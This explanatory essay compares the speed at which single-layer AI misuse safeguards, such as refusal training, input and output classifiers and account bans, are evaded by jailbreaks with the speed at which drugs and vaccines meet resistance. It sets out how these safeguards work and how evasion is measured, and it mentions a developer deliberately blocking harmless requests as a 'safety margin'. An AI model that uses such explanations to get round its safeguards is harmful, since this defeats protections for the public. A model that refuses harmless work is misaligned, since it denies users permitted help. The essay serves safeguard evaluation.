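# How Quickly Single-Layer AI Safeguards Are Evaded, Compared with Drug Resistance

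## What is a single-layer safeguard, and what counts as its evasion?

A safeguard against AI misuse is a technical measure that prevents users from getting harmful information or actions out of a model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, gives roughly this definition in its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. Chat models need safeguards because a model that can explain fermentation to a student may also be able to help someone grow a pathogen. Medicine has an older form of this problem. An antibiotic that cures an infection this year may fail against the same species of bacterium some years later, once enough bacteria have been exposed to it.

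How soon a protective measure fails depends partly on whether it is backed up by others. A single-layer safeguard is one measure whose failure alone lets the harmful outcome through. Examples include an antibiotic given on its own and a chat model protected only by its training to refuse. In a layered defence, a harmful request must get past several measures. Similarly, in combination therapy, doctors treat a patient with several drugs at once, each with a different target.

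### How developers protect a chat model

A chat model is a neural network that writes its reply one token, or small piece of text, at a time. At each step it computes the probability of each possible next token from all the text so far. Refusal training adjusts the network so that a refusal is the most probable reply to a harmful request, but the knowledge needed to answer seems to stay in the network. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that basic techniques cheaply remove trained refusals from open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter.

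A classifier is a separate model that labels text as allowed or not. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of them built at the AI company Anthropic. The developers write a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, have a language model generate many examples of each, and train the classifiers on those examples. The input classifier scores the user's request. The output classifier reads the reply as the model writes it and estimates from the text so far whether the full reply will be harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaces the input classifier with an "exchange classifier", which scores the reply together with the request because some replies look harmless on their own.

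Classifiers can also work on a model's internal activity. While a network computes a reply, it produces long lists of numbers, its activations. The simplest classifier of this type, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

$$p(\text{harmful}) = \sigma(w \cdot a + b)$$

Here $a$ is the list of activations, $w$ the weights, $b$ a constant, and $\sigma$ a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. During training, Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over neighbouring tokens so that one high score does not cause a whole reply to be flagged. A probe adds almost no computation, because the network has already computed the activations.

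Account monitoring targets the user. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sketches a typical scheme in which a developer suspends an account after repeated suspicious requests, then warns the user, then bans them, and in the worst cases reports them to the authorities. Identity checks make it harder for a banned user to come back under a new name. Large developers now combine most of these measures. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists trained refusals, system-level classifiers and offline abuse detection for the Astra model, with a stricter refusal boundary for accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk.

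### One request through two systems

Suppose a developer trains its model to refuse requests for the recipe for an imaginary "blue cake", and uses no other safeguard. When a user asks for the recipe, the model refuses, because training has made an apology the most likely reply. But there may be some wording of the request for which refusal is not the most likely reply. If the user finds it, the model writes out the recipe and the user sees it, because no other component checks the request or the reply.

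With classifiers added, the request goes first to the input classifier. If the score is above a set threshold, the system blocks the request and logs the incident. If it is below, the model receives the request and may still refuse. If the model starts writing the recipe, the output classifier scores the text as it grows and can stop it partway. The user now needs a request that passes the input classifier, that the model doesn't refuse, and that produces an answer the output classifier doesn't stop. In an automated test by Sharma and colleagues, a model with classifiers refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts that the developers had kept out of training, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers.

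Lowering the threshold catches more forbidden requests but also blocks more innocent ones, such as a question about blue icing. Anthropic blocks some harmless and low-risk requests out of caution. It calls these requests a "safety margin", and made the margin wider for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models.

Account monitoring is a second layer only for some harms, so the same system can have several layers against one harm and a single layer against another. If the blue-cake recipe fits into one answer, a ban the next morning comes too late, and the only protection was whatever could have blocked that answer. If the user needs weeks of help with the baking, a ban may well stop them before they finish. Clymer and colleagues build their argument on slow harms like this and leave the fast ones as an open question.

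### Jailbreaks and the people who look for them

A jailbreak is an input or series of inputs that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) distinguishes jailbreaks from prompt injection, in which a model or application treats attacker-controlled content, such as a web page, as instructions. The two overlap because an attacker can use prompt injection to jailbreak a model.

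A universal jailbreak is a reusable one that works on most harmful requests in a domain. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the UK AI Security Institute's attack work, contrasts a model that once said something toxic with "a recipe you can use to consistently get out harmful, accurate information". Testers set different thresholds. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, count a jailbreak as universal if its attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain the prohibited output, exceeds 75% in at least one of five domains. Cunningham and colleagues separately report attacks that answered all eight of their test questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. A method that answers seven questions in eight would meet the first threshold but not the second, so counts from different testers cannot be added together.

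Red-teaming means authorised attempts to break a safeguard to find its weaknesses. The strongest red-teamers are adaptive attackers, who change the attack in response to the defence. Natanzi and Tang describe an "adaptive query adversary" who sends many queries and uses the replies to improve them, and they list this attacker separately from an ordinary user who types prompts. Timm and colleagues left adaptive methods out of the first edition of their test, so passing it is weak evidence that a safeguard would withstand an adaptive attacker.

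Testers also have to determine which part of the system failed. One participant in the trial by Sharma and colleagues seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but the developers traced the result to a programming error. The classifier had correctly flagged the text, but the system kept sending it for up to 128 tokens afterward. The distinction would not have mattered to a user with bad intentions, and it is reasonable to count such a case as an evasion of the system, though not of the classifier.

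### Resistance and selection pressure

Resistance is a heritable change that lets a pathogen survive or multiply better in treated hosts. Bacteria make copying errors as they multiply, so among billions of cells, a few may already carry a change that makes a given drug less effective. The change brings no benefit until the drug is used, and may even slow the cell down. Treatment then kills the susceptible cells, and the carriers' descendants replace them. Biologists call the advantage that treatment gives to such variants selection pressure, and it grows as more patients take the drug. Jailbreaks undergo a similar selection, because people drop the attempts that fail and copy the ones that succeed. The comparison is limited because people can study a safeguard before trying to evade it, while bacteria mutate without any knowledge of the drug.

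### Four events that people call "failure"

Reports that a drug or a safeguard "has failed" may refer to any of four events.

| Event | In medicine | In AI |
|---|---|---|
| First success | An infection survives one course of the drug | A model gives one prohibited answer |
| Reusable method | A heritable change lets the pathogen's descendants survive as well | A jailbreak works again, on most requests in a domain |
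| Wide spread | The resistant strain passes from patient to patient and causes a sizeable share of infections | Many users get hold of the method |
| Loss of practical usefulness | Doctors stop relying on the drug for that infection | The safeguard no longer holds up the people it exists to stop |

A first success does not always lead to more. Some bacteria survive an antibiotic only because they are dormant while it is present, and their offspring are as susceptible as before. Similarly, a model may give a forbidden answer once and refuse the identical request a minute later, because most chat models generate text partly at random.

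A safeguard also doesn't have to pass through all four stages in order. A universal jailbreak in the hands of one capable person can make a safeguard useless against the harm its developer was worried about, even if the jailbreak never spreads. Spread can also work against attackers. Timm and colleagues expect word-for-word copies of public jailbreaks to perform worse, because developers patch the ones that circulate widely. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreak severity reflects some of this by separately scoring how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily an attacker can obtain it.

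A dispute in June 2026 shows the confusion that results when people do not say which event they mean. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator published screenshots as evidence of having broken through the protections of Claude Fable 5. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) described the model's restriction on cyberattacks as "bypassed within days". An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the hacker's post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of the model's safety systems, and the company stated that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak. These accounts conflict less than they appear to, because screenshots can establish a first success but not that a method works across most requests in a domain. However, Anthropic sets a high bar for a true jailbreak and has an interest in keeping it high.

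### Four measures of speed

Calendar time runs from release to the discovery of a working evasion. In practice it often runs to the day somebody announces one, which may be much later. This measure depends heavily on who has access to the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended the model for all users on June 12, after the US government imposed export controls, and restored it on July 1. A count of days since release would include almost three weeks in which the public could not attack the model.

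Expert hours count the working time of skilled testers. The UK AI Security Institute relies on this measure and used it to find a fortyfold difference between two models released six months apart. Davies calls it "a pretty rough metric". One reason is that the quicker of the two attacks was already public, so the figure leaves out the time its inventor spent. The hours can also be uncertain. Sharma and colleagues estimated their red-teaming effort from usage logs at 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

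For automated attacks, the natural unit is the number of attempts. If every attempt has the same independent chance $p$ of success, an attacker needs $1/p$ attempts on average, so an attack success rate of 0.1% means about a thousand attempts. Cunningham and colleagues divide the number of serious weaknesses testers found by the number of queries the testers sent. Two of their systems had almost the same rate, although testers took fewer hours on average to find a weakness in one than in the other.

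The fourth measure is the dollar cost of an attack. Timm and colleagues estimate the average cost of finding one universal jailbreak by random search with their own toolkit, and their estimates differ by more than a hundredfold across the models they tested. Where the search found nothing, they report a statistical lower bound. A dollar figure is easy to compare with what an attacker can afford, but it depends on prices. If a developer halves its fee per query, the safeguard becomes cheaper to break even though it hasn't changed.

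The four measures can give very different impressions of the same safeguard. Imagine a classifier that lets through one automated attempt in 20,000, which sounds very strong. Each attempt costs one cent, so an evasion costs about $200, and the expert who wrote the script needed two hours for it. The classifier looks weak in dollars and in expert hours. Suppose also that the developer has sold access only to thirty hospitals, whose staff have no reason to attack it, and that the first evasion turns up after fourteen months. The classifier then looks excellent in calendar time. If the developer opened the same system to the public, the fourteen months might shrink to a weekend, while the other three figures stayed the same.

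### Why hours of testing are not days in public use

A rough conversion makes the gap visible. Suppose an evasion takes $H$ expert hours to find. In public use $N$ people try, each for $h$ hours a day, and one of their hours is worth a fraction $s$ of an expert's. The expected number of days is then

$$\text{days} \approx \frac{H}{N \times h \times s}$$

If $H$ is 1,000 hours, 5,000 people who each spend half an hour a day at a tenth of an expert's efficiency would need four days. Twenty such people would need 1,000 days, even though the test result is the same.

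The formula assumes that strangers can divide a search neatly among themselves, but often they can't, because they repeat each other's failures and some methods may need one person's long, cumulative effort. The UK AI Security Institute expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts to develop an attack like the harder of the two it reported. Bans also slow the public down. In the test that Clymer and colleagues propose, red-teamers keep their accounts, but the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds time to their score. A second team measures how long it takes to get round the identity checks. Without the added time, an hour count understates how hard evasion would be for a user who can lose an account.

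Other factors push in the opposite direction. A safeguard is evaded as soon as one person succeeds, however long everyone else takes, and that person can then share the method. Clymer and colleagues point out that the people who find and share jailbreaks after release may have no wish to misuse the model themselves, but a malicious novice can then use those jailbreaks without having to search for them. Which effect is larger depends on how many people try and how skilled they are, and a red-team exercise measures neither. Anthropic's report of thousands of hours of testing on Fable 5 without a universal jailbreak is evidence about expert effort under test conditions. A few thousand curious users can put in as many hours on the first evening after release, though with less skill.

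## How quickly do single drugs and vaccines lose their effect?

Researchers record the failure of drugs and vaccines in calendar time because medicine has no equivalent of the hours that red-teamers count. *Why does drug resistance readily evolve but vaccine resistance does not?* (Kennedy and Read, 2017) plots both on one timeline, with a line for each product from the year it was introduced to the year someone first detected a resistant pathogen. Drug resistance commonly appears after five to ten years. Most human vaccines still protect people decades after their introduction.

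### How the timeline was built

The drug dates come from *A theoretical examination of the relative importance of evolution management* (McClure and Day, 2014), which compiled them from earlier publications on antibiotics and antimalarials. Kennedy and Read took the vaccines on the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's routine immunisation schedule and added smallpox. The smallpox line ends when the disease was eradicated, because no strain that could spread between vaccinated people ever emerged. The influenza line is dotted because the virus changes constantly whether or not people are vaccinated.

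How durable a vaccine appears depends a good deal on what counts as resistance. Kennedy and Read leave out serotype replacement, in which strains that a vaccine never targeted become more common once the vaccine has suppressed the others. This happened after the introduction of the pneumococcal vaccine, which protects against some types of a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. They exclude such replacement because the vaccine still works against its intended targets. That choice is fair for a study of evolution, but it makes vaccines look somewhat more durable than they may seem to a doctor who treats the remaining infections.

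Kennedy and Read describe several of their dates as debatable, especially the one for pertussis, or whooping cough. They used the first record of a strain that had stopped making pertactin, one of the few proteins the modern vaccine targets. But Dutch researchers had published evidence of vaccine-driven change in the bacterium in 1998, and counting that change as resistance would give an earlier date. It is also unclear how much either change has contributed to the return of whooping cough in vaccinated countries.

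The figure may also omit the worst failures, because a vaccine that resistance had made useless would probably no longer be on the schedule. Kennedy and Read consider a related bias in which developers succeeded only against pathogens with little capacity to change. They suspect that any such bias would itself reflect how vaccines work. Even so, the vaccines in use today are not a random sample of all the vaccines people have tried to make.

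Resistance has emerged against three human vaccines, those for pneumococcus, hepatitis B and pertussis. Mutant hepatitis B viruses appeared in vaccinated people shortly after the vaccine was introduced, so resistance to a vaccine can emerge as early as resistance to a drug, although this is unusual. Viruses, like bacteria, can also become resistant to drugs quickly. Resistance to influenza and herpesvirus drugs appeared within a few years of their approval in the US.

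Once resistance appears, it can spread quickly. Kennedy and Read cite a 1949 report on *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of wound and blood infections. Six years after penicillin was introduced, most samples of the bacterium grown from patients in British hospitals were resistant to it. Resistance this widespread is a much later stage of failure than the first detection of resistance.

### Five drugs and their dates

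McClure and Day warn against reading much into the date for any single drug. One reason is that published timelines often don't define the events they date. *Derivation of a Precise and Consistent Timeline for Antibiotic Development* (Stennett, Back and Race, 2022) tries to fix this for all 38 antibiotic classes (families of chemically related drugs) in clinical use. It defines first clinical use as the first treatment of a bacterial infection in a patient, which today would usually mean a mid-stage trial. It dates resistance from the first report of resistant bacteria from a patient, and gives a source for every date.

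The table below compares Stennett and colleagues' dates with those in a more general review, *Advancements in alternative approaches to address antimicrobial resistance in bacterial pneumonia* (Daraghmeh, AbuIriban and colleagues, 2025). Stennett and colleagues date drug classes, so their dates in the streptomycin, vancomycin and daptomycin rows are for each drug's class. Streptomycin was the first drug in its class, the aminoglycosides.

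| Drug | Introduction | First resistance | Gap | Events behind the dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penicillin | 1941 | 1945 | 4 years | First treatment of a patient; first report of resistant bacteria from patients (Stennett and colleagues) |
| Streptomycin | 1946 | 1946 | Less than a year | The same two events, for the aminoglycosides (Stennett and colleagues) |
| Methicillin | Not given | 1961 | Unknown | First identification of methicillin-resistant *S. aureus*, or MRSA (Daraghmeh and colleagues) |
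| Vancomycin | 1958 | 1987 or 1988 | 29 or 30 years | First resistant bacteria from patients, for the class (Stennett and colleagues); vancomycin-resistant enterococci, a group of gut bacteria (Daraghmeh and colleagues) |
| Daptomycin | 1999 or 2003 | 2005 | 6 or 2 years | First treatment of a patient or US approval; first resistant bacteria from patients (Stennett and colleagues) |

For daptomycin, the time to resistance can depend heavily on the date from which it is counted. Witzany, Bonhoeffer and Rolff (2020), in *Is antimicrobial resistance evolution accelerating?*, report that resistance appeared after two years, even though the drug's developers had tried to avoid it. Stennett and colleagues give six years from first use to resistance. The two accounts agree if Witzany and colleagues counted from US approval in 2003, because both then date the first resistance to 2005.

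The sources disagree about when resistance to penicillin first appeared. *Brief Overview of Approaches and Challenges in New Antibiotic Development* reports that scientists found in 1940 that a strain of *E. coli* made an enzyme that destroys penicillin. It then lists four resistant strains of *S. aureus* from patients in 1942 and dates widespread use of the drug to 1945, five years after the enzyme was found. The 1940 finding shows only that some bacteria already had the means to resist. The 1942 strains are harder to dismiss, because they seem to meet Stennett and colleagues' definition and would shorten the gap from four years to one.

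Some disagreements between sources have no obvious explanation. For example, Daraghmeh and colleagues say tetracycline entered use in 1945, but Stennett and colleagues say its class was not discovered until 1948.

Errors of a few years in the dates do not change the overall pattern much. In Stennett and colleagues' data, 36 of the 38 classes have a resistance date, and the median gap between first use and first resistance is four years. The gap is five years or less for 21 of the 36, including four where first use and first resistance fall in the same calendar year. Eight classes lasted more than ten years before resistance appeared, with the phenazines lasting longest, at 52 years.

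The two classes without clinical resistance are the polypeptides and the enniatins. Doctors have used the polypeptide tyrothricin only on the skin, and toxicity has limited the use of the enniatins. Neither has been exposed to as many bacteria as penicillin was, which partly explains the lack of resistance. However, researchers have also failed to produce significant resistance to tyrothricin in the laboratory, so low exposure is unlikely to be the whole explanation for that drug.

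### Whether resistance now appears sooner

Witzany and colleagues tested whether newer drugs fail faster than older ones. They used the widely cited dates for antibiotics, along with dates for antifungals used on people and crops. For each group, they plotted the years to first resistance against the year of introduction and fitted a straight line. Both lines sloped downward, meaning that resistance to later drugs tended to appear sooner. The year of introduction accounted for 29% of the variation among 18 antibiotics and 60% among 15 antifungals.

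Then they tried to trace each date to its original publication. This was very difficult for the antibiotics, and they could not verify many of the sources. They concluded that the data could not support a claim of acceleration, though the claim might still be true. They had more success with the antifungal dates. The 14 data points they could trace still showed a downward trend, although the share of variation it explained fell to 40%.

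These findings also affect Kennedy and Read's timeline, because Witzany and colleagues started their search from that paper and plotted the same antibiotic dates from McClure and Day. The drug half of the comparison therefore relies partly on dates that nobody has managed to check. This is less worrying because Stennett and colleagues later found their own sources, and their median of four years supports the claim that first resistance to a drug usually comes early.

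Witzany and colleagues offer three possible explanations for an acceleration, if there is one. First, doctors and farmers use more of these drugs than they once did. This would explain the trend only if they used the newer drugs more than the older ones, and hospitals hold some of the newer antibiotics in reserve. Second, laboratories look harder for resistance than they did in the 1950s. If this were the whole explanation, the trend would be reassuring, because it would mean that resistance had always come quickly and people had been slow to notice. Third, many newer drugs are variations on older ones, so resistance that evolved against an old drug may already work against its successor.

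The method can also produce a downward slope even if nothing has changed in the microbes. The analysis includes a drug only once someone has found resistance to it. In 2020, the longest gap possible for a drug introduced in 2010 was 10 years, compared with 70 years for a drug introduced in 1950. The analysis therefore leaves out newer drugs that will fail slowly, which makes the gaps for recent drugs look shorter.

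A rough check using Stennett and colleagues' dates shows little sign that resistance appears faster in newer classes of antibiotic. The median gap is four years for the 18 classes first used before 1960 and five years for the 18 later classes. The median for classes from 1980 onward is lower, at two and a half years, but there are only eight of them, and slow failures are most likely to be missing from this group. Resistance could still be appearing faster within a class, where a new drug is most likely to meet resistance that already exists.

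### Cases in which resistance stayed rare

In *Changing Priorities in Vaccinology*, Tagliabue and Rappuoli (2018) concluded from Kennedy and Read's analysis that resistance "inevitably emerges" after each new antibiotic and starts a process that will eventually make the drug useless.

*Exceptions to the rule* (Bhattacharya, Aluquin and Kennedy, 2024) provides the best test of this claim. Kennedy also co-wrote the 2017 timeline. The researchers noted that earlier surveys had mostly looked at pathogens for which resistance was already a problem. They instead started from a medical microbiology textbook and listed 182 combinations of 57 pathogens and 15 antibiotic classes. Two of them separately searched the literature on each combination and scored resistance as very rare or absent (0), rare (1) or not rare (2). They disagreed on a quarter of the scores, which all three then settled by discussion.

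The average score was 1.05, with a standard deviation of 0.84. Because only three scores are possible, these two numbers are enough to recover the approximate shares. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of combinations that scored 1 and 2. The mean gives the first equation below, and the mean of the squared scores gives the second:

$$p_1 + 2p_2 = 1.05$$

$$p_1 + 4p_2 = 0.84^2 + 1.05^2 \approx 1.81$$

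Subtracting the first from the second gives $p_2 \approx 0.38$, and so $p_1 \approx 0.29$. Resistance was therefore rare, very rare or absent in about 62% of the combinations, including about a third of all combinations that were in the lowest category. The other 38%, which scored 2, include combinations for which resistance was common only in some parts of the world.

Such scores involve judgement, so the team also counted laboratory results. For each combination of a pathogen and a single antibiotic, they took up to three of the most recent papers from January 2016 to June 2020 that had tested at least ten patient isolates. These 352 papers reported 425,767 tests. The median share of resistant isolates was 9% and the mean was 24%, which indicates that a minority of combinations had very high resistance. The two methods agreed moderately well, with a correlation of 0.61.

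The laboratory averages probably overstate resistance, because they leave out eight pathogens that had no usable laboratory data, most of which had low scores in the literature review. But a modern textbook may omit treatments that doctors abandoned long ago because of resistance, which would make the surviving combinations look better than the full history. Pathogens with more published research also had higher scores, so some of the low scores may be due to a lack of research.

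Bhattacharya and colleagues compared 14 possible explanations for the differences by fitting statistical models with every possible subset of them. Resistance was more common in pathogens that spread in hospitals and in those that spread indirectly, such as through air, water or insects. In the literature scores, it was less common in pathogens that live in wild animals, which seldom encounter antibiotics. A drug's total use did not predict resistance across combinations of drug and pathogen. The study is observational, and the researchers point out that doctors may prescribe a drug less once resistance is widespread, which could hide a real effect of use.

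Syphilis is the clearest exception to Tagliabue and Rappuoli's claim. Doctors have treated it with penicillin since 1944, and *Bacteriophage-Based Therapeutics for Bacterial Sexually Transmitted Infections* reports no confirmed clinical resistance. The syphilis bacterium can resist other drugs. *Putative mechanisms of ocular inflammation in syphilis* describes a study of 604 isolates from the US and Canada in which 99.2% carried mutations for resistance to macrolides, another class of antibiotic. A laboratory study suggested that mutations from one patient's infection could also give partial resistance to penicillin, but later tests on three patient isolates with the same mutations found them no less susceptible.

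Resistance also differs widely by drug in group B streptococcus, a bacterium that can infect newborns. *Clinical and Epidemiological Landscape of Antimicrobial Resistance and Virulence in Streptococcus Species* reports that about 1.7% of isolates worldwide resist penicillin, while about 80% of human isolates resist tetracyclines. Bhattacharya and colleagues also list Lyme disease, brucellosis and chlamydia as infections that antibiotics still treat effectively after many years of use.

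These cases are compatible with a median of four years to first resistance, because the timelines record the first resistant pathogen of any species. Penicillin's date, for example, is for resistance in *S. aureus*. If doctors use a drug against twenty species, the other nineteen may remain susceptible for decades after the first one adapts. The 2024 study measures how common resistance is, not how fast it arrived, so it can't replace the timelines as a measure of speed. It does show that an early first date doesn't reliably predict what will happen with a particular infection.

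### When a drug stops being worth using

Kennedy and Read note in the caption to their timeline that substantial gains to public health continued in every case after resistance first appeared. McClure and Day similarly use a faded region in their figure to show that the first observation of resistance does not mean a complete loss of effect.

In their mathematical model of drug supply, McClure and Day treat a drug as finished only when resistance reaches some threshold, such as a 10% treatment failure rate for malaria. They estimate that an antimalarial lasts five years on average. The data roughly fit an exponential distribution, in which a drug's chance of failing in the coming year doesn't depend on how long it has already lasted. On that assumption, the share of drugs that last longer than $t$ years is $e^{-t/5}$, so about 37% would outlast the five-year average and about 14% would still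 be useful after ten years.

The right threshold will differ between infections and between countries. A 10% failure rate may be acceptable for a mild infection that a doctor can treat again, but it is much less acceptable if the first failure could kill the patient. Tagliabue and Rappuoli report that the share of pneumococcus strains resistant to penicillin ranges from 5% to 60% around the world, so a drug can be past its useful life in one country and a sensible choice in another. McClure and Day acknowledge that doctors do not always abandon a drug once resistance is common.

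Vaccines can also remain useful after resistance emerges. The hepatitis B vaccine has reduced the disease despite the early appearance of escape mutants, because a mutant can exist without most people encountering it. Penicillin-resistant staphylococci were in patients by 1945 at the latest and soon dominated British hospitals. Yet more than eighty years after the first patient received penicillin, it is still the first-line treatment for syphilis and the preferred drug for protecting newborns from group B streptococcus during labour.

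## Why do single drugs fail sooner than vaccines and drug combinations?

A drug loses its effect in two steps, which Kennedy and Read call origin and spread. A resistant variant must first arise in some patient, and its descendants must then pass from host to host until they cause a noticeable share of infections. Kennedy and Read argue that single drugs fail sooner than vaccines because vaccines usually hinder both steps, while a single drug given to someone already ill does little to hinder either.

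### Origin

The first step is largely a matter of numbers. If an infection contains $N$ pathogens and each has a chance $\mu$ of carrying a resistance mutation, the expected number of resistant pathogens is $N\mu$. The chance that the infection contains at least one is

$$P = 1 - e^{-N\mu}$$

Suppose $\mu$ is one in 100 million. In an infection of a million bacteria, $P$ is about 1%. In an infection of a billion, the expected number of resistant cells is 10, and the chance that there are none is about 1 in 22,000. Even with the same drug and mutation rate, the risk therefore depends heavily on how far the infection has grown before treatment.

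Some real resistance frequencies are much higher than one in 100 million. *Origins of Combination Therapy for Tuberculosis* (Kerantzas and Jacobs, 2017) describes early work by the bacteriologist Marjorie Pyle on sputum from patients taking streptomycin. At the start of treatment, about one bacterium in 88,750 was already resistant. A patient with severe tuberculosis, which has hollowed out cavities in the lungs, may carry between $10^8$ and $10^{10}$ bacteria. At Pyle's frequency, roughly a thousand to a hundred thousand of them would be resistant before the first dose.

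Bacteria can also pick up resistance genes from other bacteria, so resistance doesn't always require a new mutation. In a simple comparison by Bhattacharya and colleagues, pathogens that can pass DNA directly from cell to cell scored 0.88 points higher on the 0-to-2 resistance scale than those that can't. The evidence for this link was only partial when the researchers considered all their factors together. Gene transfer is also unlikely to explain why drugs in general fail early. Kennedy and Read (2018), in *Why the evolution of vaccine resistance is less of a concern*, point out that it explains many cases of antibiotic resistance but plays no important part in resistance to antiviral, antimalarial or tuberculosis drugs.

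### Spread

Whether a resistant variant spreads depends on how many hosts receive the drug and on what resistance costs the pathogen. A rough model shows how the two trade off. Suppose a drug prevents a share $e$ of a susceptible strain's transmission, and a fraction $f$ of infected hosts take it. Resistance fully protects the pathogen but lowers its transmission by a share $c$ in every host. Relative to an untreated susceptible strain, the susceptible strain then transmits at an average rate of $1 - fe$ and the resistant one at $1 - c$. The resistant strain gains ground when

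$$fe > c$$

If the drug prevents 80% of transmission and resistance reduces the pathogen's transmission by 10%, resistance spreads once more than one infected host in eight takes the drug. Below that level, the susceptible strain outcompetes resistant variants, even though they keep arising. This threshold is for one pathogen and one drug. It is compatible with the finding by Bhattacharya and colleagues that total drug use did not predict resistance across many pathogen-drug pairs, because the effect of resistance on transmission may vary a great deal between pairs.

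Experiments on whooping cough have measured such a disadvantage. Strains that lack pertactin, a vaccine target, outcompete ordinary strains in vaccinated mice but lose to them in unvaccinated mice. Kennedy and Read also report that doctors isolate the pertactin-free strains more than twice as often from vaccinated patients as from unvaccinated ones.

Doctors can lower $f$ for each drug without leaving anybody untreated if they give different drugs to different patients. Researchers call this a treatment mosaic. With the figures above and one drug for everybody, the resistant strain transmits at a rate of 0.9 and the susceptible one at 0.2, a 4.5-fold advantage. Now suppose four equally good drugs each go to a quarter of patients. A strain resistant to one of them transmits freely only in that quarter, and its average rate falls to

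$$0.9 \times (0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.2) = 0.36$$

The susceptible strain still transmits at 0.2, so the resistant strain's advantage falls to 1.8-fold. In this example the mosaic slows the spread of resistance but doesn't stop it. Stopping it would take a fitness penalty of more than 50%. Kennedy and Read add that a mosaic might favour susceptible strains outright if resistance to one drug makes a pathogen more sensitive to another.

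### How vaccines hinder both steps

People receive vaccines before they encounter the pathogen, whereas doctors usually prescribe a drug once symptoms have appeared. Most infections start from a few cells or virus particles, which multiply for hours or days before the person feels ill. By then the pathogen population, $N$, may be enormous and varied, and the patient may already be infectious. A vaccinated person's immune system responds while $N$ is still small and tends to keep it small. Kennedy and Read cite studies in which tuberculosis vaccination cut the peak number of bacteria in rodents by two to five orders of magnitude and measles vaccination cut the amount of virus in monkeys at least a thousandfold. Because the expected number of resistant mutants is proportional to $N$, a population a thousand times smaller contains about a thousandth as many.

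Early action also makes partial resistance less useful to the pathogen. A mutation might let an infection last six days under treatment instead of five. If treatment begins when the patient is already infectious, the mutation adds a day of transmission, and natural selection can build on that advantage. If immunity acts early enough, neither the original strain nor the mutant reaches the numbers needed to infect someone else, so the mutation gives no advantage.

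The second reason is that a drug often interferes with only one step in a pathogen's chemistry, so one change at that step may be enough for resistance. A vaccine usually exposes the immune system to several proteins, each with several places where an antibody can bind. Kennedy and Read cite a study that found about 100 distinct antibodies against the tetanus toxin in healthy people who had received a booster. Each person's immune response therefore acts like a combination of drugs, with more components than a doctor could prescribe. Because the antibodies also differed from person to person, the response across the population acts like a mosaic, in which different patients receive different drugs.

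Laboratory work supports the explanation about targets. Measles virus and poliovirus both easily escape a single type of antibody in a dish, even though the vaccines against them have held up for decades. But the number of targets isn't the only difference, because the virus in a dish is already present in large numbers when it first meets the antibody. An experiment with influenza virus gives a cleaner comparison. The virus readily became resistant to single antibodies in the laboratory, but much less readily when researchers applied several different ones at once.

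Vaccination also reduces the amount of a pathogen in circulation, because each protected person infects fewer others. Kennedy and Read doubt that this explains much of why vaccines outlast drugs, since the effect builds up slowly. In Massachusetts, whooping cough cases fell a hundredfold only after 20 years of routine vaccination, and resistance to a typical drug would have appeared well before then. Kennedy and Read also reject the idea that drugs fail sooner mainly because patients skip pills. Missed doses give pathogens a chance to evolve resistance that a vaccine doesn't, but resistance can evolve even in patients who take every dose.

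Vaccine resistance is probably detected later than drug resistance partly because it is harder to test for. A laboratory can test a bacterium against a drug in a dish, but to show that a strain resists a vaccine, researchers need vaccinated animals or long surveillance of vaccinated people. In their 2018 review, Kennedy and Read found that in four of six cases, resistance was first suspected because of outbreaks in vaccinated populations, and they accept that other cases may have gone unnoticed. Harder testing can hardly explain the whole difference, though, because a strain that seriously weakened a vaccine would bring the disease back. For the four diseases in the review with suitable US data, rates have never returned to pre-vaccination levels.

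### The vaccines that met resistance

If early action and multiple targets protect vaccines from resistance, then the vaccines that did meet resistance should lack at least one of these features. The best-documented case is Marek's disease, a viral infection that causes paralysis and tumours in chickens. Farmers began vaccinating in 1970, and less than a decade later outbreaks were occurring in vaccinated flocks. The first vaccines lacked the benefit of early action because they kept birds healthy without stopping the virus from infecting them, multiplying to large numbers and spreading between vaccinated birds.

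Later experiments confirmed that the virus had evolved. Strains from these outbreaks caused more disease in vaccinated birds than historical strains did, and they had greater potential to spread among those birds. The mechanism is still unknown. The case fits the account of early action well, but it doesn't show whether the virus also had few targets to change. The vaccines still helped, since vaccinated birds infected with an outbreak strain fared better than unvaccinated birds infected with an ordinary one. Newer generations of vaccine now keep the disease under control.

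The second case is weaker than it first looked. The bacterium *Yersinia ruckeri* causes enteric redmouth disease in farmed salmon and trout. In 2017, Kennedy and Read attributed outbreaks in vaccinated fish to a new form of the bacterium that had lost its flagellum, the whip-like structure it swims with. Four lineages had each lost it through a different single mutation in the same pathway. If Kennedy and Read were right, the vaccine had several targets, but one mutation was enough to evade them all.

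A year later the same researchers rated the experimental evidence as mixed. Antibodies against the bacterium's cell wall provide almost all of the fish's protection, and the cell wall need not differ between the two forms. In one experiment, commercial vaccines protected less well against a European strain without a flagellum than against a standard strain with one. The pattern reversed with a vaccine made from a European strain that had a flagellum, and a second group found no consistent pattern. Strains clearly differ in how well they infect vaccinated fish, but some trait other than the flagellum must be at least partly responsible. *Yersinia ruckeri* is therefore hard to count as good evidence that a vaccine fails when one mutation defeats all its targets.

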